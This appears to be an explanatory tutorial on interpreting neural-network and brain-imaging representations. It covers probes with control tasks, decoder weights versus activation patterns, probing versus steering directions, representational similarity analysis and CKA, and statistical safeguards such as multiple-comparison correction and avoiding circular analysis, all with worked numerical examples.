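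Each trial of a brain-imaging experiment produces a list of numbers, one per measurement channel. A channel may be a voxel (a small block of tissue in a functional MRI scan) or a sensor outside the head. Because the experimenter knows what the person saw or did on every trial, a classifier can learn one weight per channel so that the weighted sum separates the conditions. The classifier should be judged by its accuracy on new trials, since one with more channels than trials can fit almost any labels. In *Spatial specificity of alpha oscillations in the human visual system*, researchers decoded the direction of people's attention from magnetic fields recorded outside the head. They sorted the recordings into six subsets with the same mix of locations, fitted the weights on five and tested them on the sixth.

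A linear probe does the same with activations. For subject number, it computes a score, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b, and predicts "plural" when the score is positive. A researcher might record the layer-6 activation just before the verb in a few thousand sentences, fit the weights on most of them, and report how many of the rest the probe classifies correctly. Repeating this for every layer gives a curve of accuracy by depth. A high point on the curve shows only that a weighted sum can separate singular from plural at that layer, not that the network computes number there. For example, accuracy at the subject's own position could be high from the earliest layer because "farmers" and "farmer" are different words.

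If the held-out sentences contain the same nouns as the training sentences, a probe could memorise that "farmers" and "clerks" are plural and score well on the test without finding anything that plural nouns have in common.

### What a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. They proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or plural noun. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "farmer" might always be tagged as a preposition. These tags follow no pattern, so a probe can succeed only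 by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018. These are some of their results for its first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
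| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. But the second can memorise arbitrary labels for words almost perfectly, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. The linear probe also memorises a good deal. On another task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Dropout, the usual way of restraining probes at the time, didn't reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

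Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to selectivity. Its method probes the model with a prompt instead of a separate classifier, and it scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper's explanation is that random tags don't prevent the activations from helping, because the activations contain the identity of the word. This seems right, and it would mean that selectivity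 measures how easily a particular probe can look up words in particular activations, not what the probe contributes by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising takes extra bits, and this measure doesn't require the careful choice of probe settings that selectivity does.

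More recent studies design the control around a specific shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a given activation from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. It scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes for a task of tracking odd and even counts averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes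 reached at least 99.97%, a gap that memorisation can't explain.

### Changing the data or the label

A probe can pass a control task and still be reading a different property that always accompanies the concept in the data. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with verbs. Suppose the only verb forms in some text are "goes" and "walk", and that one direction in the activations encodes number while another encodes which verb it is. If we remove the number direction, we can still determine the number from the verb direction, because "go" is always singular in this text and "walk" is always plural. A probe trained on this text could therefore score 100% by reading the verb, but it would be wrong every time on new text containing only "walks" and "go".

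The label can be ambiguous in the same way. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri et al., 2026) tested whether a model's activations show that its reasoning is on the right track. The study trained a transformer with 3 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on an arithmetic puzzle. In one example, the model has to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. It can do this by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75. If it starts by multiplying 6 by 75 and reaches a dead end, it has to go back.

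"On the right track" could mean that the numbers now available can still reach the target without going back, or that the final answer will be correct. The group could decode both. For the final answer, AUROC was above chance early on and reached about 0.94 by the end. But the two labels gave different directions, with a cosine of only around 0.5 even in the attention heads, where they agreed best. A probe for one is therefore a poor substitute for a probe for the other, and researchers who report that "correctness is decodable" need to specify which they tested.

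### Large weights in the wrong places

Even when a probe has passed its controls, the units with the largest weights do not necessarily carry the concept. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows this with an example simple enough to check by hand.

Let s be the signal of interest, such as whether a person is looking at a face, and let d be a distractor, such as the heartbeat. Channel 1 records both and channel 2 records only the distractor:

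x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best decoder subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, which recovers s exactly. Its weights, (1, −1), are equally large for both channels, even though channel 2 contains no trace of s and only serves to cancel the heartbeat in channel 1.

A decoding model predicts the concept from the activity. An encoding model goes the other way and predicts the activity in each channel from the concept:

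x = as + noise

The vector a, which Haufe and colleagues call the activation pattern, shows how strongly each channel reflects the concept. In the example it is (1, 0). We can recover it from the decoder by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. If s and d are independent with variance 1, then x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The multiplication gives

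2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 for channel 1

1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 for channel 2

For a single concept, the pattern a is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels and w is the decoder's weight vector. Each channel's entry in a is therefore proportional to the covariance between that channel and the decoder's output. The weights and the pattern point in the same direction if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rarely true of brain recordings or network activations.

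The useless channel can even get the larger weight. In Haufe and colleagues' second example, two conditions differ only in channel 1, with means of 1.5 and −1.5, but noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. Channel 1 alone correlates with the condition at 0.83 and channel 2 alone at 0.04. The best linear decoder reaches 0.92 with weights proportional to (1, 2). Multiplying these by the noise covariance,

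1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.42

−0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

again shows that only channel 1 reflects the condition. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who decides where to cut by the classifier's weights, and who could remove the wrong tissue.

Neuroscientists now apply this correction routinely. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* compares brain regions by the size of the corrected values and ignores their sign, which can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the conditions are labelled. The guide *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* recommends the corrected model for interpretation but not for predicting responses to new stimuli, because it is not guaranteed to be well tuned for that.

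The correction also doesn't remove confounds. Suppose people's hearts beat harder when they see a face, so that s and d have a correlation of 0.5. The decoder (1, −1) still recovers s exactly, but the covariances of the two channels with s are now 1.5 and 0.5, so the pattern assigns some of the signal to channel 2. This describes the data accurately, because channel 2 does change when a face appears, but it is a bad guide to where the face signal itself is.

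### Directions for reading and directions for steering

The same arithmetic explains why a good probe direction can be a poor steering direction. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are now units in a network, and an experimenter adds (1, −1) to the activation. The decoded signal x₁ − x₂ rises by 2, but the second unit falls by 1, just as it would if the distractor had fallen by 1. Adding (1, 0) raises the signal by 1 and leaves the distractor alone. If the later layers compute x₁ − x₂, the probe direction has twice the effect on the signal but also has a side effect. If they use only x₁, the change to x₂ is wasted. A fair comparison of the two directions therefore requires measuring side effects too.

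Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made this comparison in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a family of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it, Σ is the covariance within the two groups, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects strongly for the covariance and gives a direction suited to probing. When λ is very large, only the mean difference remains. In Haufe and colleagues' second example, the two ends of this family are (1, 2) and (1, 0). With unlimited data, the Haufe correction turns the ideal probe into exactly the mean difference.

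Sadeghi and Becker measured how well each direction separated held-out examples and how much adding it to the activations changed the output. To compare the directions fairly, they scaled each one so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. They studied truthfulness and sentiment. Adding a truthfulness direction should make true answers more likely relative to false ones, and adding a sentiment direction should favour positive words over negative ones.

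In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering. Probing worked best with λ near the average variance within the groups, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98. AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. A simple model of steering, in which only the part of the push along the mean difference has any effect, predicted the best region for steering in every case.

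How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, it steered about equally well, and a direction between the two beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%. That advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering, so it probably came more from the texts than from sentiment. For a third concept, whether the model lacked a correct answer, the probe direction made two of the models decline to answer uncertain questions about as often as the mean difference did. The results cover directions computed by formula, not probes trained step by step, and equal disturbance on Wikipedia sentences may not mean equal disturbance on other text. Still, the mean difference is worth trying before a probe's weights for steering, and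 it is easier to compute.

Reading and steering also transferred differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models on neutral text, then used the maps to transfer concept directions from one model to the other. For truthfulness and sentiment, a transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. Part of this difference comes from the AUROC scale, which stops at 1 and compresses gaps near the top. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79% and still kept a larger share in 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the loss in steering.

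### Decodable and used

A network may not use all the information that can be decoded from it, partly because training doesn't necessarily remove what the task doesn't require. In *Decoding the Brain*, the philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein (2019) similarly argued against the "decoder's dictum" in neuroscience, the assumption that successful decoding from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence of what the pattern represents. A classifier can use differences between two conditions even if the brain can't. On their view, a pattern represents something only if the system itself uses the pattern that way, so decoding must be linked to behaviour before it supports claims about representation.

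A common reply is that the choice of decoder matters. Haufe and colleagues mention that a linear decoder resembles a neuron because both take weighted sums of their inputs. If a linear decoder succeeds, then in principle one downstream neuron with the right connections could read the information in a single step. This is at least some evidence that the information is in a usable form, which success with a complicated decoder wouldn't provide. The reply is stronger for networks than for brain scans. A voxel averages over very many neurons, and no neuron receives voxels as input. In a network, the next layer receives the same vector as the probe and starts by taking weighted sums of it. But that layer's weights are already fixed, and they may give no weight to the probe's direction.

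One way to test whether the rest of the system uses the information is to check whether the decoder's output predicts behaviour. Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) did this with classifiers trained on activity from across the human visual system and found that only some decodable signals predict how people categorise objects, a result Hu and colleagues cite. The link was strongest towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps to recognise objects. This narrows the search considerably, but it is still a correlation. Objects that look typical of their category might produce clearer patterns in a region and also be easier to categorise, without that region contributing to the decision.

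In networks, researchers can control the training task as well. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues cite, studied models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models encoded linguistic properties that this task didn't require. Some of that information was already in the word vectors the models started from. A probe for tense or number would succeed in such a model, and a researcher could easily conclude that the model had learned to use that property for the task.

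Nwadike and colleagues then tested directly whether their puzzle-solving model used information about correctness, by steering it towards correct answers. Adding mean-difference directions to the attention heads fixed at most 5 wrong answers out of 256 problems and spoiled 4 right ones. Vectors that the group had optimised to make correct answers more likely fixed 5 and spoiled 3. Probe directions applied to all 22 heads fixed 3 and spoiled 7. Varying the layer, the position and the number of interventions didn't produce a consistent benefit either. The steering did change how long the model worked and how often it went back.

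These results show that high decodability doesn't guarantee a useful steering direction, whether the direction comes from the probe or the mean difference. The model might still use its signal of correctness to decide when to go back. Amplifying that signal might not help even then, because a signal that the current numbers lead to a dead end doesn't determine which two numbers to combine next. The 256 problems tested are also too few to rule out a small benefit.

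Grammatical number is an easier target, because it has two values and directly determines the form of the verb. Guerner and colleagues used concept erasure, which removes the information a linear classifier would need to read a concept, to find a single direction for verbal number. By changing the activation along that direction, they could control whether two language models produced singular or plural verbs. The same approach didn't give them control over grammatical gender in French.

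## Comparing the geometry of representations

Researchers use a probe to look for one concept along one direction. They can also study how a layer arranges a whole set of inputs, meaning which inputs get similar activations and which get different ones. Neuroscientists call this arrangement the representational geometry. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) describe the study of this geometry as a generalisation of linear decoding, because the distances between all the activity patterns depend on every direction at once.

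### Representational similarity analysis

Researchers usually can't compare a brain with a network neuron by neuron, because they don't know which neuron corresponds to which unit. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini proposed comparing distances between responses instead. If both systems respond to the same 50 pictures, researchers can measure the distance between each system's responses to every pair of pictures. They can then compare the two sets of distances, even if one system has 200 voxels and the other 4,096 units. One set can also come from a hypothesis. For example, if a layer represents grammatical number, distances should be small between sentences with the same number and large between the rest.

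Take four sentence openings that cross the number of the subject with the number of the other noun:

- A: The farmer near the clerk always
- B: The farmer near the clerks always
- C: The farmers near the clerk always
- D: The farmers near the clerks always

A researcher records the activation at "always", so that the current word is the same in all four. Suppose the layer has two units, with activations A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 3) and D = (1, 3). The analysis first computes the distance between every pair, then writes down what each concept predicts, with 0 for "same" and 1 for "different". Researchers usually arrange these numbers in a square matrix, but a list holds the same information:

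| Pair | Distance | Prediction from subject | Prediction from other noun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A, D | 3.16 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 3.16 | 1 | 1 |
| B, D | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C, D | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last step is a rank correlation between the distances and each prediction. Kendall's tau-a takes every two rows of the table, 15 comparisons in all, and checks whether the distance and the prediction put them in the same order:

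τ = (agreements − disagreements) / 15

The subject's number predicts a difference in 8 of the 15 comparisons and is right every time, so τ = 8/15 = 0.53, the highest score possible for a prediction with so many ties. The other noun's number is right 4 times and wrong 4 times, so τ = 0. The representations in this layer are therefore arranged by the subject's number rather than the other noun's. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends tau-a for yes-or-no predictions like these because other rank correlations tend to score yes-or-no predictions above more detailed ones, even when the detailed one is true.

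Despite the score of 0, unit 1 encodes the other noun's number perfectly, and a probe would find it. The scores also depend only on ranks, so they would still be 0.53 and 0 if the other noun moved the activation by 2.9 instead of 1. Four stimuli are far too few for a real study. There are only three ways to split them into two pairs, so a meaningless split would get the top score one time in three. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, used 96 images, which give 4,560 distances. These distances aren't independent, because each image contributes to 95 of them. Schütt and colleagues therefore estimate uncertainty by resampling whole stimuli rather than single distances, and they also resample the people tested.

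### Why noise inflates distances

Two noisy measurements of the same thing differ, so noise makes distances too large on average. Suppose the true difference between two activity patterns is δ in one channel and the measurement adds an error e. The squared difference is

(δ + e)² = δ² + 2δe + e²

The middle term averages out, since e is positive as often as it is negative. But e² is never negative, and *Representational models* attributes the bias to these squared noise terms being summed over the channels. If some stimuli have noisier measurements than others, even the order of the distances can be wrong.

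The remedy is to measure the difference twice, on independent data, and multiply the two results:

(δ + e₁)(δ + e₂)

Errors from independent data are uncorrelated, so the average is δ². Neuroscientists call the sum over channels a cross-validated distance. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can be negative, because a measure that averages 0 when the true distance is 0 must sometimes fall below 0.

Sampling variation can inflate the distance between two mean activations in networks as well as brains. A network gives the same activation every time it reads the same sentence, but its activations vary between sentences. Suppose researchers compare the mean activation for 20 singular subjects with the mean for 20 plural ones in a layer of 4,096 units, and each unit varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 1. Even if grammatical number had no effect, the expected squared distance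 between the two means would be 4,096 × 2/20, or about 410. With 200 sentences of each kind, it would be 41. A rare kind of sentence will therefore look unusually far from everything else unless the researchers cross-validate, ideally with different nouns in the two halves of the data.

### Centred kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers more often compare layers by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues popularised in 2019. It uses similarities instead of distances. First subtract the layer's mean activation from every activation. Then let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j in one layer (multiply them unit by unit and add up), and let Lᵢⱼ be the same for the other layer. In its usual linear form,

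CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

with each sum running over all i and j. The result is 1 if the two layers have the same geometry up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if no direction in one correlates with any direction in the other.

The CKA between the layer in the example and an imaginary layer that contains only the subject's number is 0.99. With an imaginary layer that contains only the other noun's number, it is 0.11. CKA weights concepts by variance, which grows with the square of the distance, so the other noun, which moves the activation a third as far as the subject does, gets a ninth of the score. If the other noun moved the activation by 2.9 instead of 1, the values would be 0.73 and 0.68, so CKA shows a near-tie that the ranks don't show.

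The measures differ in which changes to a layer they ignore:

| Change to the activations | Rank correlation of Euclidean distances | Rank correlation of correlation distances | Linear CKA | Accuracy of the best linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reorder the units | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Multiply everything by one positive number | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
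| Rotate the space | Ignores | Can change | Ignores | Ignores |
| Add the same vector to every activation | Ignores | Can change | Ignores | Ignores |
| Stretch one direction | Can change | Can change | Can change | Ignores |

Correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns across units, was the standard choice in early brain studies.

The last row matters most for locating concepts. If we multiply unit 1 in the example by 10 and divide the next layer's weights on that unit by 10, the network computes exactly what it did before. But changing the other noun now moves the activation by 10, while changing the subject moves it by only 3, so the rank correlations swap and we would conclude from the analysis that the other noun organises the layer.

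In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2023), MohammadReza Davari and colleagues derived how CKA responds when a subset of the data moves in one direction, and showed that it can change a great deal even if the classes remain linearly separable. They could also alter a network's CKA values substantially while leaving its behaviour mostly intact. Outliers are an extreme case. If one layer encodes only the subject's number in sentences A to D, as ±1, and another encodes only the other noun's, their CKA is 0. Adding a fifth sentence that both layers place 10 away from the others along a spare unit raises it to 0.998. Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024) found outliers of this sort in language models, where a handful of activation values, often at the first token, were thousands of times larger than typical ones. A high CKA between two layers may reflect little more than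 these outliers, so it is worth recomputing without them.

### The shape of one concept's responses

Manifold analysis looks at all the responses to one concept together, such as the activations for every picture of a dog. The set of these responses is the concept's manifold. One common measure of its dimension is the participation ratio,

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the variances along the manifold's principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variation. Equal variances in three directions give D = 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2.

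Separability depends on this dimension and on how large the manifolds are compared with the distances between them. Researchers measure separability as capacity, the number of manifolds per unit that a flat boundary can typically divide into two arbitrary groups. Capacity is 2 for single points in random positions and lower for extended manifolds. Uri Cohen and colleagues (2020) found that object manifolds in image classifiers became smaller and lower-dimensional in later layers, and that capacity rose. Capacity is more informative about large sets of categories than about grammatical number, which has only two manifolds and one division that matters.

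### Different mechanisms with the same geometry

Test sentences in which the two nouns always differ in number, like B and C in the example, can mislead a distance analysis as well as a probe. Suppose one layer encodes only the number of "farmer" and another encodes only the number of "clerks". The distance between any two such sentences is the same in both layers, so representational similarity analysis would score the layers as a perfect match.

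Marin Dujmović and colleagues (2023) produced the same effect in image classifiers. They trained networks on photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the category, so the networks could classify by the pixel and ignore the object. They then compared these networks with networks trained on ordinary photographs and with recordings from primate visual cortex. When they placed the pixels so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between categories in the other system, the two systems got high similarity scores, although they relied on entirely different information. The scores also depended heavily on which images they used for the comparison.

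### Variance and importance

Confounds are a familiar problem with a familiar solution, but *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports a problem that remains when the concepts are statistically independent. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small four-layer network to give two answers about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to give both perfectly on new lists.

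The team then examined the last layer before the outputs, where either answer can be computed as a weighted sum of the activations. The easy answer explained over 50% of the variance in those activations and the hard one around 5%, according to the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*. On a plot of the first two principal components, the activations formed two clean clusters for the easy answer and showed almost no trace of the hard one. When the team kept only those two components, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard answer.

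A direction that explained little variance could still control the network's output. For each answer, Lampinen and colleagues steered the network along the mean difference between its "yes" and "no" activations. Steering along either direction could flip the corresponding answer on every test item, and it left the other answer unchanged except at extreme strengths. The hard answer flipped with a smaller push, as expected if its "yes" and "no" activations are closer together.

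Several causes seem to contribute:

- Learning order. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more variance. Training on the hard answer first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.
- The number of ways to compute a feature. "Exactly one of X and Y" can be computed as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and the two leave different traces in the layer. When the team trained the hard answer first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs as part of its representation, the gap disappeared.
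- Frequency. A feature present in 10% of the training data took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%.
- The number of possible answers. In transformers trained to answer questions about English sentences, the identity of a noun explained more variance just before the output than whether it was singular or plural.

The last of these affects the search for grammatical number, because distances in such a layer would mostly group sentences by whether they are about farmers or clerks, and number could look minor.

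The direction of the bias varies. Some image networks with connections that skip layers represented shape more strongly than colour, though shape was harder to learn. When trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, and moderate dropout, the small networks ended up slightly biased towards the hard answer. In image tasks that involved judging whether two objects matched, the biases had almost vanished by the last layer. So researchers can't simply correct for a fixed bias towards easy features. In general, though, the variance a concept explains seems to be a poor measure of how much the network depends on it.

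Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on several hard features and others only on easier features of the same inputs. The networks trained on the hard task had representations less similar to each other's than to those of the networks trained on the easy task, which couldn't do the hard task at all. Neuroscientists often treat the similarity between two people's brains as a ceiling on the score a model could achieve. In this experiment, a model could exceed that ceiling without performing the computation of interest.

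Sparse autoencoders probably have the same problem, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, since high-variance features cause the largest reconstruction errors. In principle, the mismatch between geometry and computation can be total. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so every intermediate state looks like noise to anyone without the key. But it is very slow, which is some reason to expect that trained networks don't work this way.

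### Controls, several measures and interventions

Crossing the concepts in the stimulus set, as in sentences A to D, removes confounds like the clerks and the added pixel, but it doesn't solve the problem of unequal variance, which arose in Lampinen and colleagues' study even though the features were already independent. Fitting both predictions at once helps more. In the four-sentence example, the squared distances are 9 times the subject's prediction plus 1 times the other noun's, so a regression detects both concepts where the rank correlation detected only one. Holding the dominant concept fixed also works, since any distance left between A and B must come from the other noun. Both methods require the researcher to think of the weaker concept in advance.

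Using several measures takes little extra work, and running a probe alongside a distance analysis would expose the error about the other noun. But if the measures share a bias, their agreement may be weak evidence. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results when they replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which depends less directly on variance. Ignoring variance altogether would create another problem, because every direction would then count equally, and in their small network all but two directions of the last layer were irrelevant to the outputs.

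Interventions give stronger evidence that a concept matters, but they don't show that the list of concepts is complete, because researchers mostly intervene on what distances, probes or principal components have already turned up. A strong push along one direction can also mask the others, making one of several mechanisms look like the only one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full account of the system's behaviour and checking which parts of it the known representations explain. This is easy in the small network because there are only two answers, and the network's failure on the hard one after the team cut the layer down to two components immediately shows that something is missing.

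Language models do too many things for anyone to list, but a researcher can run the same check on one behaviour. For example, she can keep only the directions she has found and test whether the model still picks the right verb. The choice of test sentences matters. Dan Friedman and colleagues (2023) simplified small transformers by keeping only the top principal components of some internal vectors. The simplified models did well on examples like those in training but failed on harder ones, so "the farmer near the clerks knows" would be a better test than "the farmer knows".

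## Guarding against false discoveries

A researcher who searches thousands of units, layers and directions for grammatical number will find some that seem to track it, even if none really do. Neuroscientists ran into this problem first, because a single brain scan also produces a great many measurements.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett, Abigail Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. As they describe in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, they compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. They counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 tests, and if the voxel belonged to a cluster of at least three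 such voxels. Many studies at the time used similar thresholds. The analysis found active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and spinal column.

A typical scan contains about 130,000 voxels. If none of them respond to the photographs, a significance threshold of 1 in 1,000 produces 130 false positives on average. Requiring significant voxels to form clusters removes fewer false positives than it would if each voxel's noise were independent, because neighbouring voxels share noise. Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which a slightly looser threshold, combined with a minimum cluster of ten voxels, found "significant" clusters in pure noise almost every time.

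Correcting for the number of tests eliminated the salmon's activity, even when the corrected thresholds were relaxed from 5% to 25%. Every major software package already included these corrections, but 67 of the 260 relevant studies that the journal *NeuroImage* published in 2008 hadn't used them.

### Correcting for the number of tests

Suppose a researcher takes the 50 leading principal components in each of BERT's 12 layers and tests each one for a correlation with some label. Even if the label has nothing to do with the activations, these 600 tests will give an average of 30 significant results at a 5% threshold. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a chance correlation in layer 5 will often reappear in layers 6 and 7, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that BERT represents the concept in its middle layers.

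The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/600 = 0.000083. This keeps the chance of any false positive across all the tests at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. But it misses weak effects. With 300 sentences, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.11 to pass the uncorrected test and about 0.23 to pass the corrected one.

A false-discovery-rate correction instead limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. The usual procedure, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank k at which

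pₖ ≤ (k/600) × 0.05

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure accepts every result up to the last rank that passes its limit. If that is the 40th, with a p-value of 0.003 against a limit of 0.0033, the researcher accepts 40 results and should expect at most about two to be false. Bonferroni would keep only those with p-values below 0.000083. When no effect is real, every finding is false, so the procedure, like Bonferroni, returns nothing at least 95% of the time. That is why neither correction left any active voxels in the dead salmon's brain scan. Controlling the false-discovery rate seems better for a first pass when an intervention experiment will test every result, and Bonferroni for a claim that rests on one particular unit.

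Neither correction works unless the researcher counts every test. If she reports 600 tests but tried each one with three token positions, two ways of averaging and two datasets, she ran 7,200.

*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, shows how much the choice of analysis method matters. Seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain-imaging data, and no two teams used the same procedure. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority about whether the data supported a given hypothesis, compared with the half that an even split would produce. Some teams reached different conclusions even though their intermediate brain maps were very similar.

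### Circular analysis

Measured effects can still be inaccurate after correcting for the number of tests. In circular analysis, or double dipping, researchers use the same data to select units and to measure how strongly they respond. In 2009, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, and Edward Vul and colleagues, drew attention to this problem in brain imaging. Vul's group argued that circular analysis had inflated correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

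Suppose a layer has 4,096 units, none of which responds to grammatical number, and we record their activations on 100 singular and 100 plural sentences. If each unit's activation has a standard deviation of 1, the measured difference between its plural and singular averages has a standard deviation of √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14. The 1% of units with the largest difference in favour of plurals will have an average difference of about 0.38 on these sentences, which looks like a modest but respectable effect. The same units will have an average difference of about zero on new sentences.

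Selection also exaggerates real effects. In the earlier example, a component with a true correlation of 0.15 passes the Bonferroni threshold only when chance raises its measured correlation above 0.23, so reporting the measured value overstates the effect by at least half.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a less obvious case. A manipulation has no overall effect on a population of neurons, but when researchers group the neurons by their activity before the manipulation, the quiet ones seem to have become more active and the busy ones less so. Some of the quiet neurons were quiet only by chance and would have moved back towards the average without the manipulation. Analysis can also become circular when researchers look at the data before deciding what to test. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* quotes a study that reports choosing its time windows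 after inspecting the difference between conditions. More often, researchers alternate between plotting and testing for months and lose track of which came first. Researchers studying a neural network make the same mistake when they plot probe accuracy by layer and then test the best layer on the same sentences.

The remedy is to select on one part of the data and measure on another, as with the functional localizer. Bennett and colleagues note that selection can then use a lenient threshold, because the measurement step will expose the false positives. The second part of the data must not be used to make any choices, including the choice of layer and token position.

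The two halves also have to be independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found that 12% of the papers in a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience* treated related measurements as independent, and he suspected another 36% of doing so. Similarly, a thousand sentences built from ten nouns provide only ten nouns' worth of evidence about plural nouns in general. This is another reason to use different nouns in the two halves.

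### A test against random networks

Held-out data protect against noise in the sample, but a result can hold up on new data and still have nothing to do with what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, demonstrates this with a BERT model whose weights are all random. It averages the activations for each of 300 film-review texts and correlates every principal component in every layer with whether the text is positive or negative. Many of the correlations are significant at the 5% level. The paper deliberately reports them without correcting for multiple tests, and they are not expected to survive a correction. But a simple probe on the same activations also predicts sentiment better than chance on held-out texts, and correcting for multiple tests will not remove that result.

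The proposed solution is to run the whole analysis again on many random networks and compare. If T is the score on the real network, such as a probe's accuracy, and B is the number of random ones, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

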